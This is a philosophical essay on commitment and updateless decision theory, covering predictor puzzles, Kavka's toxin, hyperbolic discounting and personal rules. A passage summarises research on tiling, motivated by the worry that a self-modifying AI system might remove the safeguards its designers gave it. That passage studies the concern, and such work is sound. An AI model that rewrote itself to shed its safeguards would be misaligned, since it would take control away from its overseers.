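An EDT agent who commits on Tuesday treats both predictors alike, since she hasn't seen inside the boxes and her commitment is evidence about both. The date still matters to her because of what she has learned by then. Suppose Omega has tossed a coin for each of two games of counterfactual mugging. She learned on Monday that the first coin fell tails, and she will hear about the second on Wednesday. On Tuesday she commits to refusing in the first game and paying in the second.

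### One commitment for every case

These agents knew which games were coming. Nesov's agent learned of her game only after the coin had landed, too late to make a commitment specific to it. She could have made a more general one beforehand. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes that people commit now to doing "whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to". He calls this the great commitment. It is a meta-commitment because it covers cases the agent has not thought of yet.

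Schmied starts with blackmail. Omega knows something embarrassing about the agent and threatens to publish it unless she pays $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, and does so only because it predicted that she would pay. An agent committed to refusing is therefore very unlikely to be threatened. Schmied then considers Parfit's hitchhiker. Standing at the cash machine in town, the agent thinks it irrational to hand over the $1,000 for her rescue from the desert, but she pays because she would have committed to paying if she had thought of it.

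This view appeals to causal decision theorists because they can agree to all this and still maintain that paying is irrational. Schmied says decision theory studies which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" studies how people should make their future selves choose irrationally. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a similar distinction in a comment on the essay. He thinks CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT the rational decision algorithm, and that Newcomb's problem shows that the best algorithm does not always produce the best act. Schmied offers the idea as a bridge between the two camps and finds the LessWrong view closer to the truth.

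Schmied also claims that anyone who makes the great commitment will act as an FDT agent would. The Tuesday example casts doubt on this. Schmied calls the commitment tautologically good, but the agent has to judge what is good by the theory she holds when she makes it. A CDT agent would prefer a version that exempts the Monday predictor, since she calculates that the exemption is worth $1,000, whereas an FDT agent would not exempt it. A reader of Schmied's essay raised a similar problem about evidence, which is that the commitment would make someone updateless only about what she learns after making it.

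Schmied replies that the date hardly matters for human beings, because no predictor has studied them closely enough to make a forecast that depends on whether they will adopt FDT or make the great commitment. That seems right for most people, so FDT and the great commitment would seldom lead to different choices in practice. They still differ for an agent whose predictor did examine her earlier, as in Meacham's case of a forecast made before her birth.

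The great commitment also doesn't settle how to work out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Schmied regards this as a separate question, and thinks an EDT agent could make the commitment too. But in the smoking lesion case, an EDT agent who sees a commitment to smoke as evidence of the lesion would commit to abstaining, while an FDT agent would smoke. So the claim holds only if the agent already evaluates her options as FDT does, and if she makes the commitment before any relevant prediction or observation.

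### Newcomb's Revenge

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that a rational agent might bind herself to take one box if she knew the game was coming. She would then take one box without deciding to, as an automaton would. But he disputes that everyone should bind themselves in this way without knowing what they will face.

Schwarz's counterexample is a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she believes the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent's choice in the Revenge doesn't affect what is in the box, so everyone takes both boxes. Those who would take one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and those who would take both get $1,001,000. If the predictions are perfect and an agent is equally likely to face either game, two-boxers get $500 more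 on average. Schwarz sees no reason to think Newcomb's problem is more likely than the Revenge.

One of his readers did see a reason. People often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, which is like Newcomb's problem, whereas hardly anyone rewards a person for being the sort who would abuse trust. A reply beneath the post questioned how common the resemblance is, since people care about integrity, their reputation and one another as well as the money at stake.

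Schwarz's example is a reason not to commit to taking one box without considering what other games might come up. It is a weaker objection to the great commitment, which requires the agent only to do whatever it would have been best to commit to. If the agent's prior made the Revenge as likely as Newcomb's problem, the best policy would be to take both boxes in each, and a UDT agent would follow it.

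### Would a theory choose itself?

When the CDT agent rewrites her responses on Tuesday, she uses CDT to decide to stop following it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision theory for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can ask whether a theory recommends itself. Meacham makes this precise with the comprehensive strategies he uses in cohesive decision theory. Relative to given beliefs and preferences, a theory is self-recommending if the strategy its followers carry out is among those the theory ranks best.

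No theory should have to pass this test from every standpoint. An agent may expect to forget something, to start valuing money above happiness, or to give in to temptation, as the alcoholic does. She then has reason to want her later self to follow some other rule, however good her theory is. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update correctly, keep their values and stick to their theory.

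CDT and EDT still fail the test. Before looking into transparent Newcomb boxes, an EDT agent would expect to do far better by following a rule of always taking one box. A CDT agent offered Satan's apple would prefer to follow a rule of stopping after a hundred pieces. Meacham finds that both theories pass if agents can always bind themselves, because an agent can then reach the outcome of any strategy she likes.

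Self-recommendation tests whether a theory is consistent with itself, and a theory can pass while its followers end up poor. For example, if the forecast was made before she was born, a CDT agent who can bind herself still ranks taking both boxes as the best strategy, and she will probably find box B empty. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because an agent whose theory fails has a reason, by that theory's own standards, to give it up. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with research in this area, describes a closely related requirement as severe enough to rule out many bad answers.

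### Why a UDT agent can do without binding

That requirement is called tiling. A property tiles if an agent that has it never prefers to change herself or her successors in a way that would lose it. The name comes from the way a tile repeats across a floor. Demski and colleagues study tiling because an AI system able to rewrite itself might remove the safeguards its designers gave it. Earlier work, from 2013, studied agents who act only on what they can prove, and ran into an obstacle from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Demski and colleagues instead consider agents who maximise expected utility.

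Binding can be treated as a kind of self-modification, an action that fixes how the agent will respond to some other observation. Suppose that each such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing in the agent. Any policy π then has an effective policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. For example, a hitchhiker's policy might be to fit herself in the desert with a device that will force her to pay in town, and to refuse to pay if nothing forces her. Her effective policy is to pretend to fit the device and then pay anyway.

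The theorem rests on an assumption called Policy Fairness, which is that the value of a policy depends only on its effective behaviour:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E_p(u | π\* = π₁) = E_p(u | π\* = π₂)

As before, p is the agent's prior, u is her utility and π\* is the policy she follows. Given this assumption, Theorem 1 states that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying herself. The proof is short:

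1. Let π be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no self-modification.
2. Taking the effective policy of eff(π) therefore changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. This means that π and eff(π) have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility.
4. A UDT 1.1 agent compares all policies, including eff(π). So for every self-modifying policy, she has an alternative that is just as good and leaves her unmodified.

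The hitchhiker can get her ride by using the device and paying, or by paying without it. If the device costs anything, she does better without it. A CDT agent would need the device, because otherwise she would refuse to pay once in town.

Policy Fairness rules out predictors who reward or punish agents for how they think rather than for what they would do. Newcomb's Revenge satisfies it, since the demon responds to what the agent would do in another game. That supports Schwarz's view that the Revenge is no less fair than the original. But the assumption fails in some ordinary situations. Suppose the driver is a poor judge of character but can tell a genuine binding device from a fake. He will give a ride only to someone who has fitted one, so a UDT agent would fit one too. She can do without binding herself only when other people respond to her policy itself, not when they can check only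 for locks and contracts.

### Trusting a self she cannot predict

Demski and colleagues find Theorem 1 unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent selects every response in a single calculation, so she never has to trust a later self to work anything out. They want a result that respects what they call the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a later self without foreseeing exactly what it will do. If she could foresee every move her later self would make in a chess game, she could play those moves now.

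UDT 1.0 fits this principle better, because the agent chooses one response at a time while uncertain about the others. But she may then have a reason to bind herself. For example, the agent with the red and green buttons presses red because she thinks her other instance probably will too, which gives her an expected $4. She would pay up to $6 to force the other instance to press green, because she could then press green too and get $10.

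Theorem 2 therefore adds an assumption called Policy Coordination: if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each response in it must also look at least as good to her when she considers it alone. The button case violates this assumption because pressing green on both turns is the best policy, but each green press looks worse than a red one. With Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify herself. Demski and colleagues object that, in their own theorem, the agent trusts herself only because the theorem assumes her decisions already look good to her.

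Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions that require her to reason about how her later self decides.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action fixes exactly one other response, and cannot force further modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying herself is worth the same as imitating the modification, given that she makes the forced response anyway |
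| Faith in Joint Argmax | She values "whatever later response belongs to the best pair" at least as highly as if she knew which response that was |
| Action Coordination | She is certain that the later response that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | She is certain that her later self will follow UDT 1.0, though not what it will choose |

Suppose the agent is considering an action now that would force a particular response later. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that this action is worth no more than the best pair of responses she could make, one now and one later. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that she loses nothing by leaving the later response to a calculation that looks for the best pair. Given Action Coordination, she can replace that calculation with the simpler one that UDT 1.0 carries out, and given Knowledge of Decision Procedure, she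 knows that her later self will carry it out. So she can get at least as much by choosing well now without binding her later self.

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax a rather strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about her own probabilities, which is difficult to do without contradiction. Limited Self-Modification is a severe assumption too. They expect it can be relaxed, but not entirely for an agent who learns from experience, because she can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to herself.

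Action Coordination seems just as doubtful, since it again excludes cases like the one with the buttons. The alcoholic lacks Knowledge of Decision Procedure. She doubts that she will follow any decision theory at the bar, so even if she accepts UDT, she has a reason to leave her money at home.

In notes for a follow-up called "Communication & Trust", Demski (2025) recounts trying to improve the results by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate, an idea from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he started over several times. *Tiling Without Omniscience* takes another approach, allowing the agent to misjudge the value of her later choices. If Faith in Joint Argmax holds only up to an error ε and the other assumptions hold exactly, modifying herself can look at most ε better to her than staying as she is. Under further conditions on how she learns,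 the average error over time shrinks to zero. Occasional large errors are still possible, however, and she may not be able to undo a change she makes to herself during one of them.

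## Why must a policy be kept now if it is to pay off later?

An agent not bound by a lock or contract can still back out of a policy. When the hitchhiker reaches town, she has had her ride and still has her $1,000, and nothing will stop her from leaving without paying. She may wonder why she can't enjoy the benefit of a policy and then drop it. Whether she can do so depends on what the driver was forecasting.

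### A policy with a convenient exception

Suppose her policy is to pay the driver unless paying can no longer help her. This sounds like a sensible amendment, since it only excuses her from payments that would be wasted. The trouble is how often the exception applies:

1. The driver forecasts what she will do in town, and gives her a ride only if he expects her to pay.
2. By the time she is in town she has had the ride, so paying can no longer help her.
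3. The exception therefore applies whenever she has the chance to pay, and she never pays.
4. Someone with no policy at all never pays either.
5. A driver who forecasts what people do will treat the two of them alike and leave both in the desert.

Sincerely thinking of herself as someone who pays doesn't help her. Adopting the full policy in the desert and adding the exception in town won't work either, as long as the driver's forecast accounts for her changing her mind.

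A policy can have narrower exceptions and still work. The exception in "pay unless someone robs me on the way" would seldom apply, so a driver could still expect his money, and the best policy may well include that exception. An exception ruins the policy only if it covers most of the cases the driver cares about.

Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her and the driver is right with probability a, whichever policy she has. If she would pay, she gets a ride whenever he is right. If she would refuse, she gets one only when he is wrong. Paying is the better policy when

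a × $999,000 > (1 − a) × $1,000,000

which is true once a exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025.

| How often the driver is right | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 60% | $599,400 | $400,000 |
| 99% | $989,010 | $10,000 |

So the driver needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. At exactly 50% accuracy, he picks up payers and refusers equally often, so payers lose $500 on average without improving their chance of being picked up.

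To someone already in town, refusing to pay looks better however accurate the driver's predictions are. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers meet a driver who is right 99% of the time, about 990 payers and 10 refusers reach town. Each refuser who arrives is $1,000 richer than each payer. Someone who compared only the arrivals might conclude that refusing was the better policy, because the comparison leaves out the 990 refusers still in the desert.

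Even if the hitchhiker is sure that she will pay, it will be because she decides to. She might overlook this if she believes the driver is never wrong, since he predicted that she would pay and the payment therefore seems settled. In *Prediction and Decision* (2026), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi distinguishes whether an outcome is certain from whether it depends on a person's decision. Someone with a 30% genetic risk of a terminal illness, for example, may be unsure whether she will get it and yet unable to do anything about it. Hieronymi also imagines neuroscientists who can make someone decide to go for a walk, and who tell him that they will. He can be sure that he will walk, but like the hitchhiker he still has to make the decision, and predicting it is not the same as making it.

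### Refusing blackmail

Schmied's blackmail case, in which Omega demands $100 only from agents it expects to pay, has the same structure. If publication of the agent's secret would cost her $1,000 and Omega always carries out its threats, paying saves her $900 once she has been threatened. But if her policy is to refuse unless she has actually been threatened, she pays every time, because she can only refuse a threat that someone has made. Omega then has as much reason to threaten her as to threaten anyone else who pays.

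If Omega is right 99% of the time, an agent who would pay receives a threat with probability 0.99 and expects to lose $99. An agent who would refuse receives one with probability 0.01 and expects to lose $10, so refusing is the better policy. But this requires a much more accurate predictor than the hitchhiker's case does. Publication costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so refusing is better only if it makes threats less than a tenth as likely, which means Omega must be right more than about 91% of the time. If a blackmailer sends the same letter to everybody, refusing doesn't make a threat less likely, and an agent who refuses loses $1,000 instead of $100.

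### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

People also have trouble keeping to their plans when nobody is predicting them. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, credits the economist Robert Strotz with first suggesting, in 1956, that people have to plan around foreseeable changes in their own preferences. Later writers distinguish three ways of choosing over time, which the hitchhiker's case illustrates.

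| Type of chooser | How she plans | In the desert | In town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Adopts the plan that looks best now and assumes she will carry it out | Sincerely promises to pay | Would refuse |
| Sophisticated | Works out what she will prefer at each later stage, and considers only plans she would then carry out | Knows that she would refuse | Would refuse |
| Resolute | Adopts the best plan and carries it out because she settled on it | Sincerely promises to pay | Pays |

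A driver who predicts well leaves both the naive and the sophisticated chooser behind. The sophisticated chooser understands her position better, but this gets her a ride only if she can find a way to bind herself. If the driver is right 99% of the time, binding herself would be worth $979,010 to her.

Sophisticated choice is the orthodox view. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. Fumagalli lists him with Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Gregory Kavka among the critics who argue that standard rational choice theory is self-defeating, because people who follow it satisfy their preferences less well than they would by following some other theory. A sophisticated chooser can reply that the resolute hitchhiker throws away $1,000 in town. The two sides disagree about whether having settled on a plan gives a person a reason to carry it out.

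A resolute chooser acts like a UDT agent in the hitchhiker's case, but only if she has already made a plan. Suppose the driver finds her unconscious, judges from her face that she would pay, and takes her to town. She wakes up with no resolution to keep. A UDT agent would still pay, because she does what it would have been best to plan, even if she never made the plan.

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) applies a similar idea to dealings between people. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for her, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate in return, even where she could gain by cheating, and protects herself against everyone else. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

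Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and leaves the other with nothing. Half the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability q. On average,

- a constrained maximiser gets 1 + p/2 − q/2 dollars
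- a straightforward maximiser gets 1 + q dollars

Constrained maximisers therefore do better than straightforward maximisers when p is more than three times q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average $1.35 and straightforward maximisers $1.20. If people are easier to fool, so that q rises to 0.4, the averages are $1.25 and $1.40. Someone who plans to be a constrained maximiser but cheats whenever she is trusted is a straightforward maximiser, and she does well only if the people she meets are poor judges.

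Gauthier concluded that if a disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too. Parfit rejected this inference. Both accept that being trustworthy can benefit an agent, so the payoff figures can't settle their disagreement.

### Being paid for an intention

In a puzzle that Kavka published in 1983, the benefit depends only on what the agent intends, rather than on a forecast of what she will do, as in the cases so far. A billionaire offers her $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. A brain scan at midnight will show whether she intends to drink it. If she does, she will have the money before it is time to drink, and she can keep it even if she never drinks the toxin.

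Suppose a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $999,000, and not intending to drink is worth nothing. Intending to drink and then changing her mind would be best, because she would get the full million without the illness. In this game, she seems to do better by making an exception to her policy when it is convenient.

It is hard to see how she can sincerely intend at midnight to drink in the afternoon if she knows that she will have no reason to drink by then and will act accordingly. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she won't drink, so she can't form the intention and gets nothing. The resolute chooser gets the money and drinks. The naive chooser sincerely intends to drink and gets the money, then notices that she has no reason to drink and doesn't. She does better than the other two here, although she would have been left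 behind in the desert.

Her success depends on not foreseeing her change of mind, and it may be hard to repeat. Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, replaces the toxin with a more realistic case. A mediocre film actor has to play a man about to be sent down a terrifying toboggan run. He can't fake the fear, so he signs up to do the run himself, although a stuntman is available. Once the scene is shot, he could back out. When Ainslie put such cases to audiences, someone would occasionally point out that an actor who had backed out once would find it hard to believe in his own intention if the scene had to be reshot. This gives him a reason to go down the run, unless he knows that the director has finished with the scene.

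Kavka's rules forbid the agent to give herself an outside incentive, such as a bet with a friend that she will drink. *resolutions and rational bootstrapping* (*Philosophy, et cetera* blog, 2009) suggests that she needs an internal equivalent, which Ainslie had called a "private side bet". She stakes something of her own, such as her ability to trust herself next time, on keeping the resolution, which gives her a new reason to drink.

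Gauthier argued more directly that drinking is rational because forming the intention was. Others have defended drinking by arguing that the intention amounts to a promise to oneself. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that both arguments fail. The puzzle still shows that the case for keeping a policy depends heavily on what the other party responds to. If the billionaire paid according to a reliable forecast of whether she would drink, she could no longer win by changing her mind, and she would be in the same position as the hitchhiker. If the scanner detects only intentions, she has to keep the policy only if she can't form an intention she knows she won't carry out.

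### When is it reasonable to reconsider?

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) holds that intentions should be fairly stable. Reconsidering a plan takes time and attention, and other plans often depend on it, so someone who reconsidered at every chance would get little done. She still has to reconsider sometimes, or she would keep to plans that had become pointless. Bratman therefore assesses a decision about whether to reconsider mostly by whether it comes from habits that generally serve the person well.

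In later work, Bratman added a test for cases of temptation. His example is a pianist who performs every night and has decided to have only one glass of wine with dinner beforehand. When a friend offers a second glass, the pianist briefly wants it more than a good performance. On Bratman's test, if the pianist would later regret giving in and be glad to have held firm, he has a reason to keep to his plan. Someone who decides not to drink Kavka's toxin will have no such regret, since she already has the money, so Bratman thinks she should not drink it.

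The hitchhiker seems to pass Bratman's test for refusing to pay as well. She would be home, still have her $1,000, and have little or nothing to regret. A driver who could tell that she lived by the test would therefore leave her in the desert. The test suits temptation because the drawbacks of the pianist's choice come after it, whereas the hitchhiker receives her benefit before she chooses.

Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) treats a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. It is reasonable for her not to reconsider it when she meets the temptation it was meant for, especially if temptation is likely to distort her judgement. It is reasonable to reconsider if the situation has changed so much that the resolution no longer serves its purpose, or if she faces a problem she didn't have in mind when she made it.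 The hitchhiker expected to feel reluctant to hand over the money, so on this account she has some reason not to reconsider. But her judgement in town is as clear as it ever was, so if she does reconsider, Holton's worry about distorted judgement gives her no grounds for distrusting the argument that she needn't pay because she has already had her ride.

Ainslie wants to explain how someone can think about a temptation, consider what each option now offers, and still resist. He is therefore dissatisfied with any account on which people resist temptation by not thinking about it. His explanation starts from the fact that the same temptation usually comes back.

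### "I will start next time"

A smoker who means to quit can tell herself that she will have this cigarette and stop tomorrow. One cigarette does very little harm, and if she does stop tomorrow, she gets nearly all the benefit of quitting. Wang and Monterosso (2025) point out in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* that she can say the same thing tomorrow. If she has been planning to stop "soon" for five years, she has little reason to believe the plan this time.

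A simple model of impatience shows why the delay is so attractive. Suppose someone values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days:

value = amount / (1 + delay)

She then values 100 tomorrow at 50, so she takes 60 today instead. Five days ahead of the same choice, she values the 60 at 60/6 = 10 and the 100 at 100/7, or about 14.3, so she plans to wait for the 100. But when the day comes, she takes the 60. Psychologists call this way of valuing delayed rewards hyperbolic discounting.

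Now suppose she will face this choice five times, once every five days. These are the values of three plans from where she stands today:

| Plan | Today's choice | The four later choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 60 | 60 | 22.1 | 82.1 |
| Always wait for the 100 | 50 | 33.0 | 83.0 |
| Take the 60 today, then wait for the 100 from next time on | 60 | 33.0 | 93.0 |

Starting next time is easily the best of the three if she can count on doing it. But in five days the next pair will be worth 60 and 50 to her, as today's pair is now, and starting next time will again look best. If she follows this reasoning each time, she always takes the 60. She expects rewards worth 93.0 but gets rewards worth 82.1, which is less than she would have had by always waiting.

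The philosopher Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer shows that postponement can go wrong without this kind of impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may permanently move up one setting in return for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each time he prefers to take the money and stop later. Near the top he would be in excruciating pain, which he would not accept for any fortune on offer.

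Waiting until next time is a sound plan when the reason for waiting will be gone by then. A runner with a sprained ankle can plan to start training next month because she expects her ankle to heal. A smoker who has booked into a clinic where she can't get cigarettes can believe that she will stop on the day she arrives. Someone on a strict diet may make an exception for her own wedding, because that reason won't apply to her other meals. Anyone considering a delay can check whether the reason for it would have been just as good last time and will be just as good next time.

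A hitchhiker who keeps her money after a ride and resolves to pay the next driver gives that driver no more reason to trust her than this one had. She doesn't pay now because she has already had the ride, and the same will be true when the next driver asks for payment.

### Personal rules

In the table, always waiting is worth more than always taking the 60, although the 60 is worth more in today's choice. The larger reward is worth more in every later choice, and the values of distant rewards fall slowly enough that these small advantages add up to more than the 10 she loses today by waiting. This effect depends on the shape of the discounting. If she instead halved the value of every reward for each day of delay, today's choice would still be 60 against 50, but both values in each later pair would shrink in the same proportion, so always taking the 60 would be worth more however many choices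 she added together.

The smoker can't choose the whole series today, because she will be free to choose again in five days. Ainslie thinks people deal with this by treating today's choice as a test case. If she gives in now, she has reason to expect that she will give in next time, and she becomes less confident that she will ever stop. Holding out makes the future she wants more credible to her. A personal rule, in this sense, is a standard for her own conduct that she keeps to because each choice is evidence about the later ones.

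In the example, waiting today gives her 10 less than giving in, and waiting on all four later occasions is worth about 11 more than giving in on all of them. Waiting today is therefore worthwhile only if it is strong enough evidence to raise the probability that she waits on all four, rather than giving in on all four, by about 91 percentage points. If she expects ten choices instead of five, about 61 points are enough. This may be one reason why people make rules about habits they expect to have for a long time.

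Ainslie defends the idea with a thought experiment he devised with John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who craves a cigarette that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Resisting seems pointless. It also seems pointless if the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, because one cigarette is harmless. Audiences agreed that she had no incentive to refuse in either case. Ainslie infers that refusing is normally worthwhile because of its bearing on her later choices. The smoker might also refuse because she dislikes breaking her word to herself, but the audiences' answers suggest that few people find that reason sufficient.

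Ainslie also describes a game in which members of a lecture audience choose one after another. Anyone who cooperates earns a dime for herself and for everybody else in the room, while anyone who defects gets a dollar for herself alone. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so she gains only if it leads more than nine later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. If nearly everyone before her has defected, her cooperation will hardly reverse the trend. If most have cooperated, her defection might end a run that would have earned her more. Ainslie sees a person's successive selves as players in such a game. This explains why a first lapse can do so much damage, and why people look for clear lines, such as no alcohol at all, that leave little room to argue about what counts as a lapse.

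Doing something in order to have evidence that one is the kind of person who does it seems suspicious. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mention an experiment in which people kept their hands in cold water for longer when they believed this indicated a strong heart, although doing so did not strengthen their hearts. Resisting temptation is different, according to the notes, because someone who refrains from smoking in order to see herself as able to refrain really is refraining.

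For the same reason, a CDT agent can keep a personal rule. The smoker will remember tomorrow what she did today, and the memory will influence what she does next. The hitchhiker's choice cannot influence the driver in this way, because he has already made his decision. If a CDT smoker knew she would completely forget tonight's cigarette, she would have no precedent to protect. Forgetting would make no difference to the hitchhiker, because the driver would still have left her in the desert if he had expected her to refuse to pay.

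### Experiments on linked choices

The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) tested whether people become more patient when they make a series of choices all at once. They offered students a smaller sum immediately or a larger one a week later, on five weekly occasions. Students who had to choose for all five weeks at the start took the larger sum substantially more often than students who chose each week, and the effect was greater when the reward was pizza instead of money.

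Bundling works on animals too. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, let eight rats choose between two levers. One gave 150 microlitres of sugar solution after three seconds, and the other gave between 25 and 150 microlitres at once. In some sessions each press delivered the chosen reward once, and in others three times in a row, with the same delay each time. The rats chose the delayed reward significantly more often when it came in threes. Because a single press determined all three rewards, the rats did not need to think of one choice as a precedent for later ones.

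In most such experiments with people, bundling also increased the total amount at stake, and people tend to be more patient about larger sums anyway. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, avoided this problem by keeping the totals the same. They asked 252 adults online to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, paid in one, three or nine instalments. On average, participants would accept a gap of about 266 days to get the larger sum with a single payment, 443 days with three instalments and 715 days with nine. These results were close to what Stein and Madden predicted by adding up hyperbolically discounted values, although individuals varied too much for a statistical test to establish that the two matched.

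A single choice fixed the later rewards for all these participants and rats, which is closer to binding than to keeping a rule. Kirby and Guastello came nearer to Ainslie's idea with a third group. They told these participants that their first choice would probably predict their later ones, but left them free to choose differently each week. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review from 2019, reports that the suggestion made people more patient, though less so than a forced choice for the whole series. Stein and Madden are more cautious, noting that the effect was significant for food but not for money. Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues later found a significant effect for money among cigarette smokers, who chose every two weeks after hearing a similar suggestion.

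These results suggest that people respond to the thought that today's choice is a sign of later ones, though they might also have taken the experimenter's remark as a hint about which answer was sensible. Some consumer psychologists have proposed that thinking about a series of choices can instead weaken self-control, presumably because people who expect more chances find it easier to put off making the better choice.

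To study the effect of a lapse, Monterosso and colleagues had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and occasionally misreported the other player's move. When two players had been cooperating, a single false report of defection reduced cooperation for many rounds. When they had been defecting, a false report of cooperation had no significant effect beyond the next round. Ainslie sees the same asymmetry in willpower, where trust is easier to lose than to restore. But the players were responding to another person, and what people say about their own willpower gives his account little support. When Ainslie asked people who were trying to break a habit whether giving in today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, they were almost as likely to answer no as yes.

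The students and smokers could gain by being patient because their larger rewards were still to come. None of these experiments included a predictor who had already rewarded participants for what they were about to do. To test whether people keep a policy in the hitchhiker's position, an experimenter would have to give money only to people predicted to repay it, and then leave them free to keep it.

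## Is it rational to keep a policy when it can only cost you?

The hitchhiker in town has at least had her ride. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has received nothing when Omega asks for $100, and she knows she never will. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, but she could gain from it only if the coin fell heads, and she now knows it didn't. If she never resolved to pay, it is hard to see why that average should still matter to her.

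### MacAskill's Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives an example with higher stakes. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes that box she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to forecast her choice, and put a bomb in Left only if the forecast was that she would take Right. The predictor's forecasts are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and a note says that she was predicted to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again.

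MacAskill didn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and one of his readers pointed out that this matters. If it saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. A UDT agent who sees a bomb then concludes that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and she pays the $100 like anyone else. The case is awkward for UDT and FDT only if the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a bomb. Schmied rewrote the case to make this explicit. The figures below use his version but keep MacAskill's $100.

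Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars, and that she takes Left for free whenever it is empty.

| What she would do on seeing a bomb | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong (probability 10⁻²⁴) | Expected loss beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, and she loses nothing | Left contains a bomb, and she dies | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | Left contains a bomb, and she pays $100 | Left is empty, and she loses nothing | Just under $100 |

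Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than about $10²⁶. People run much greater risks of death to save $100, for example by driving across town to a cheaper shop. So an FDT or UDT agent who values her life about as much as other people do takes Left, even though she can see the bomb.

She does so only because the predictor is so accurate. If the forecasts were wrong 1% of the time, Left would be the better policy only for someone who valued her life at less than $9,900, and a UDT agent would take Right. At one error in a million, that threshold rises to about $100 million. Such accuracy also makes it extremely unlikely that anyone with the Left policy will ever see a bomb.

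### The case for dropping the policy

MacAskill objects that taking Left violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each option would give her should choose the option that gives her the most. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility, or any view about predictors, to compare burning to death with losing $100. Paying Omega after tails violates the principle too. MacAskill says a similar principle about near-certainty would do just as well for anyone who thinks we should never be completely certain of a fact about the world.

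Schwarz made much the same complaint in 2018, in comments based on his review of the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay, because she has already received the threat and can't change that. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

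Supporters of FDT say that its followers are better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people one compares. Those who pay do much better than those who refuse among people who have already been threatened. But those who would refuse may do better among everyone who might have been threatened, because blackmailers mostly leave them alone. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime would care about the wider group. But the engineer could instead build a CDT agent with so much pride that, when threatened, it would prefer ruin to giving in.

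In Schwarz's Procreation example, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his place reasons that he already exists, and stays childless.

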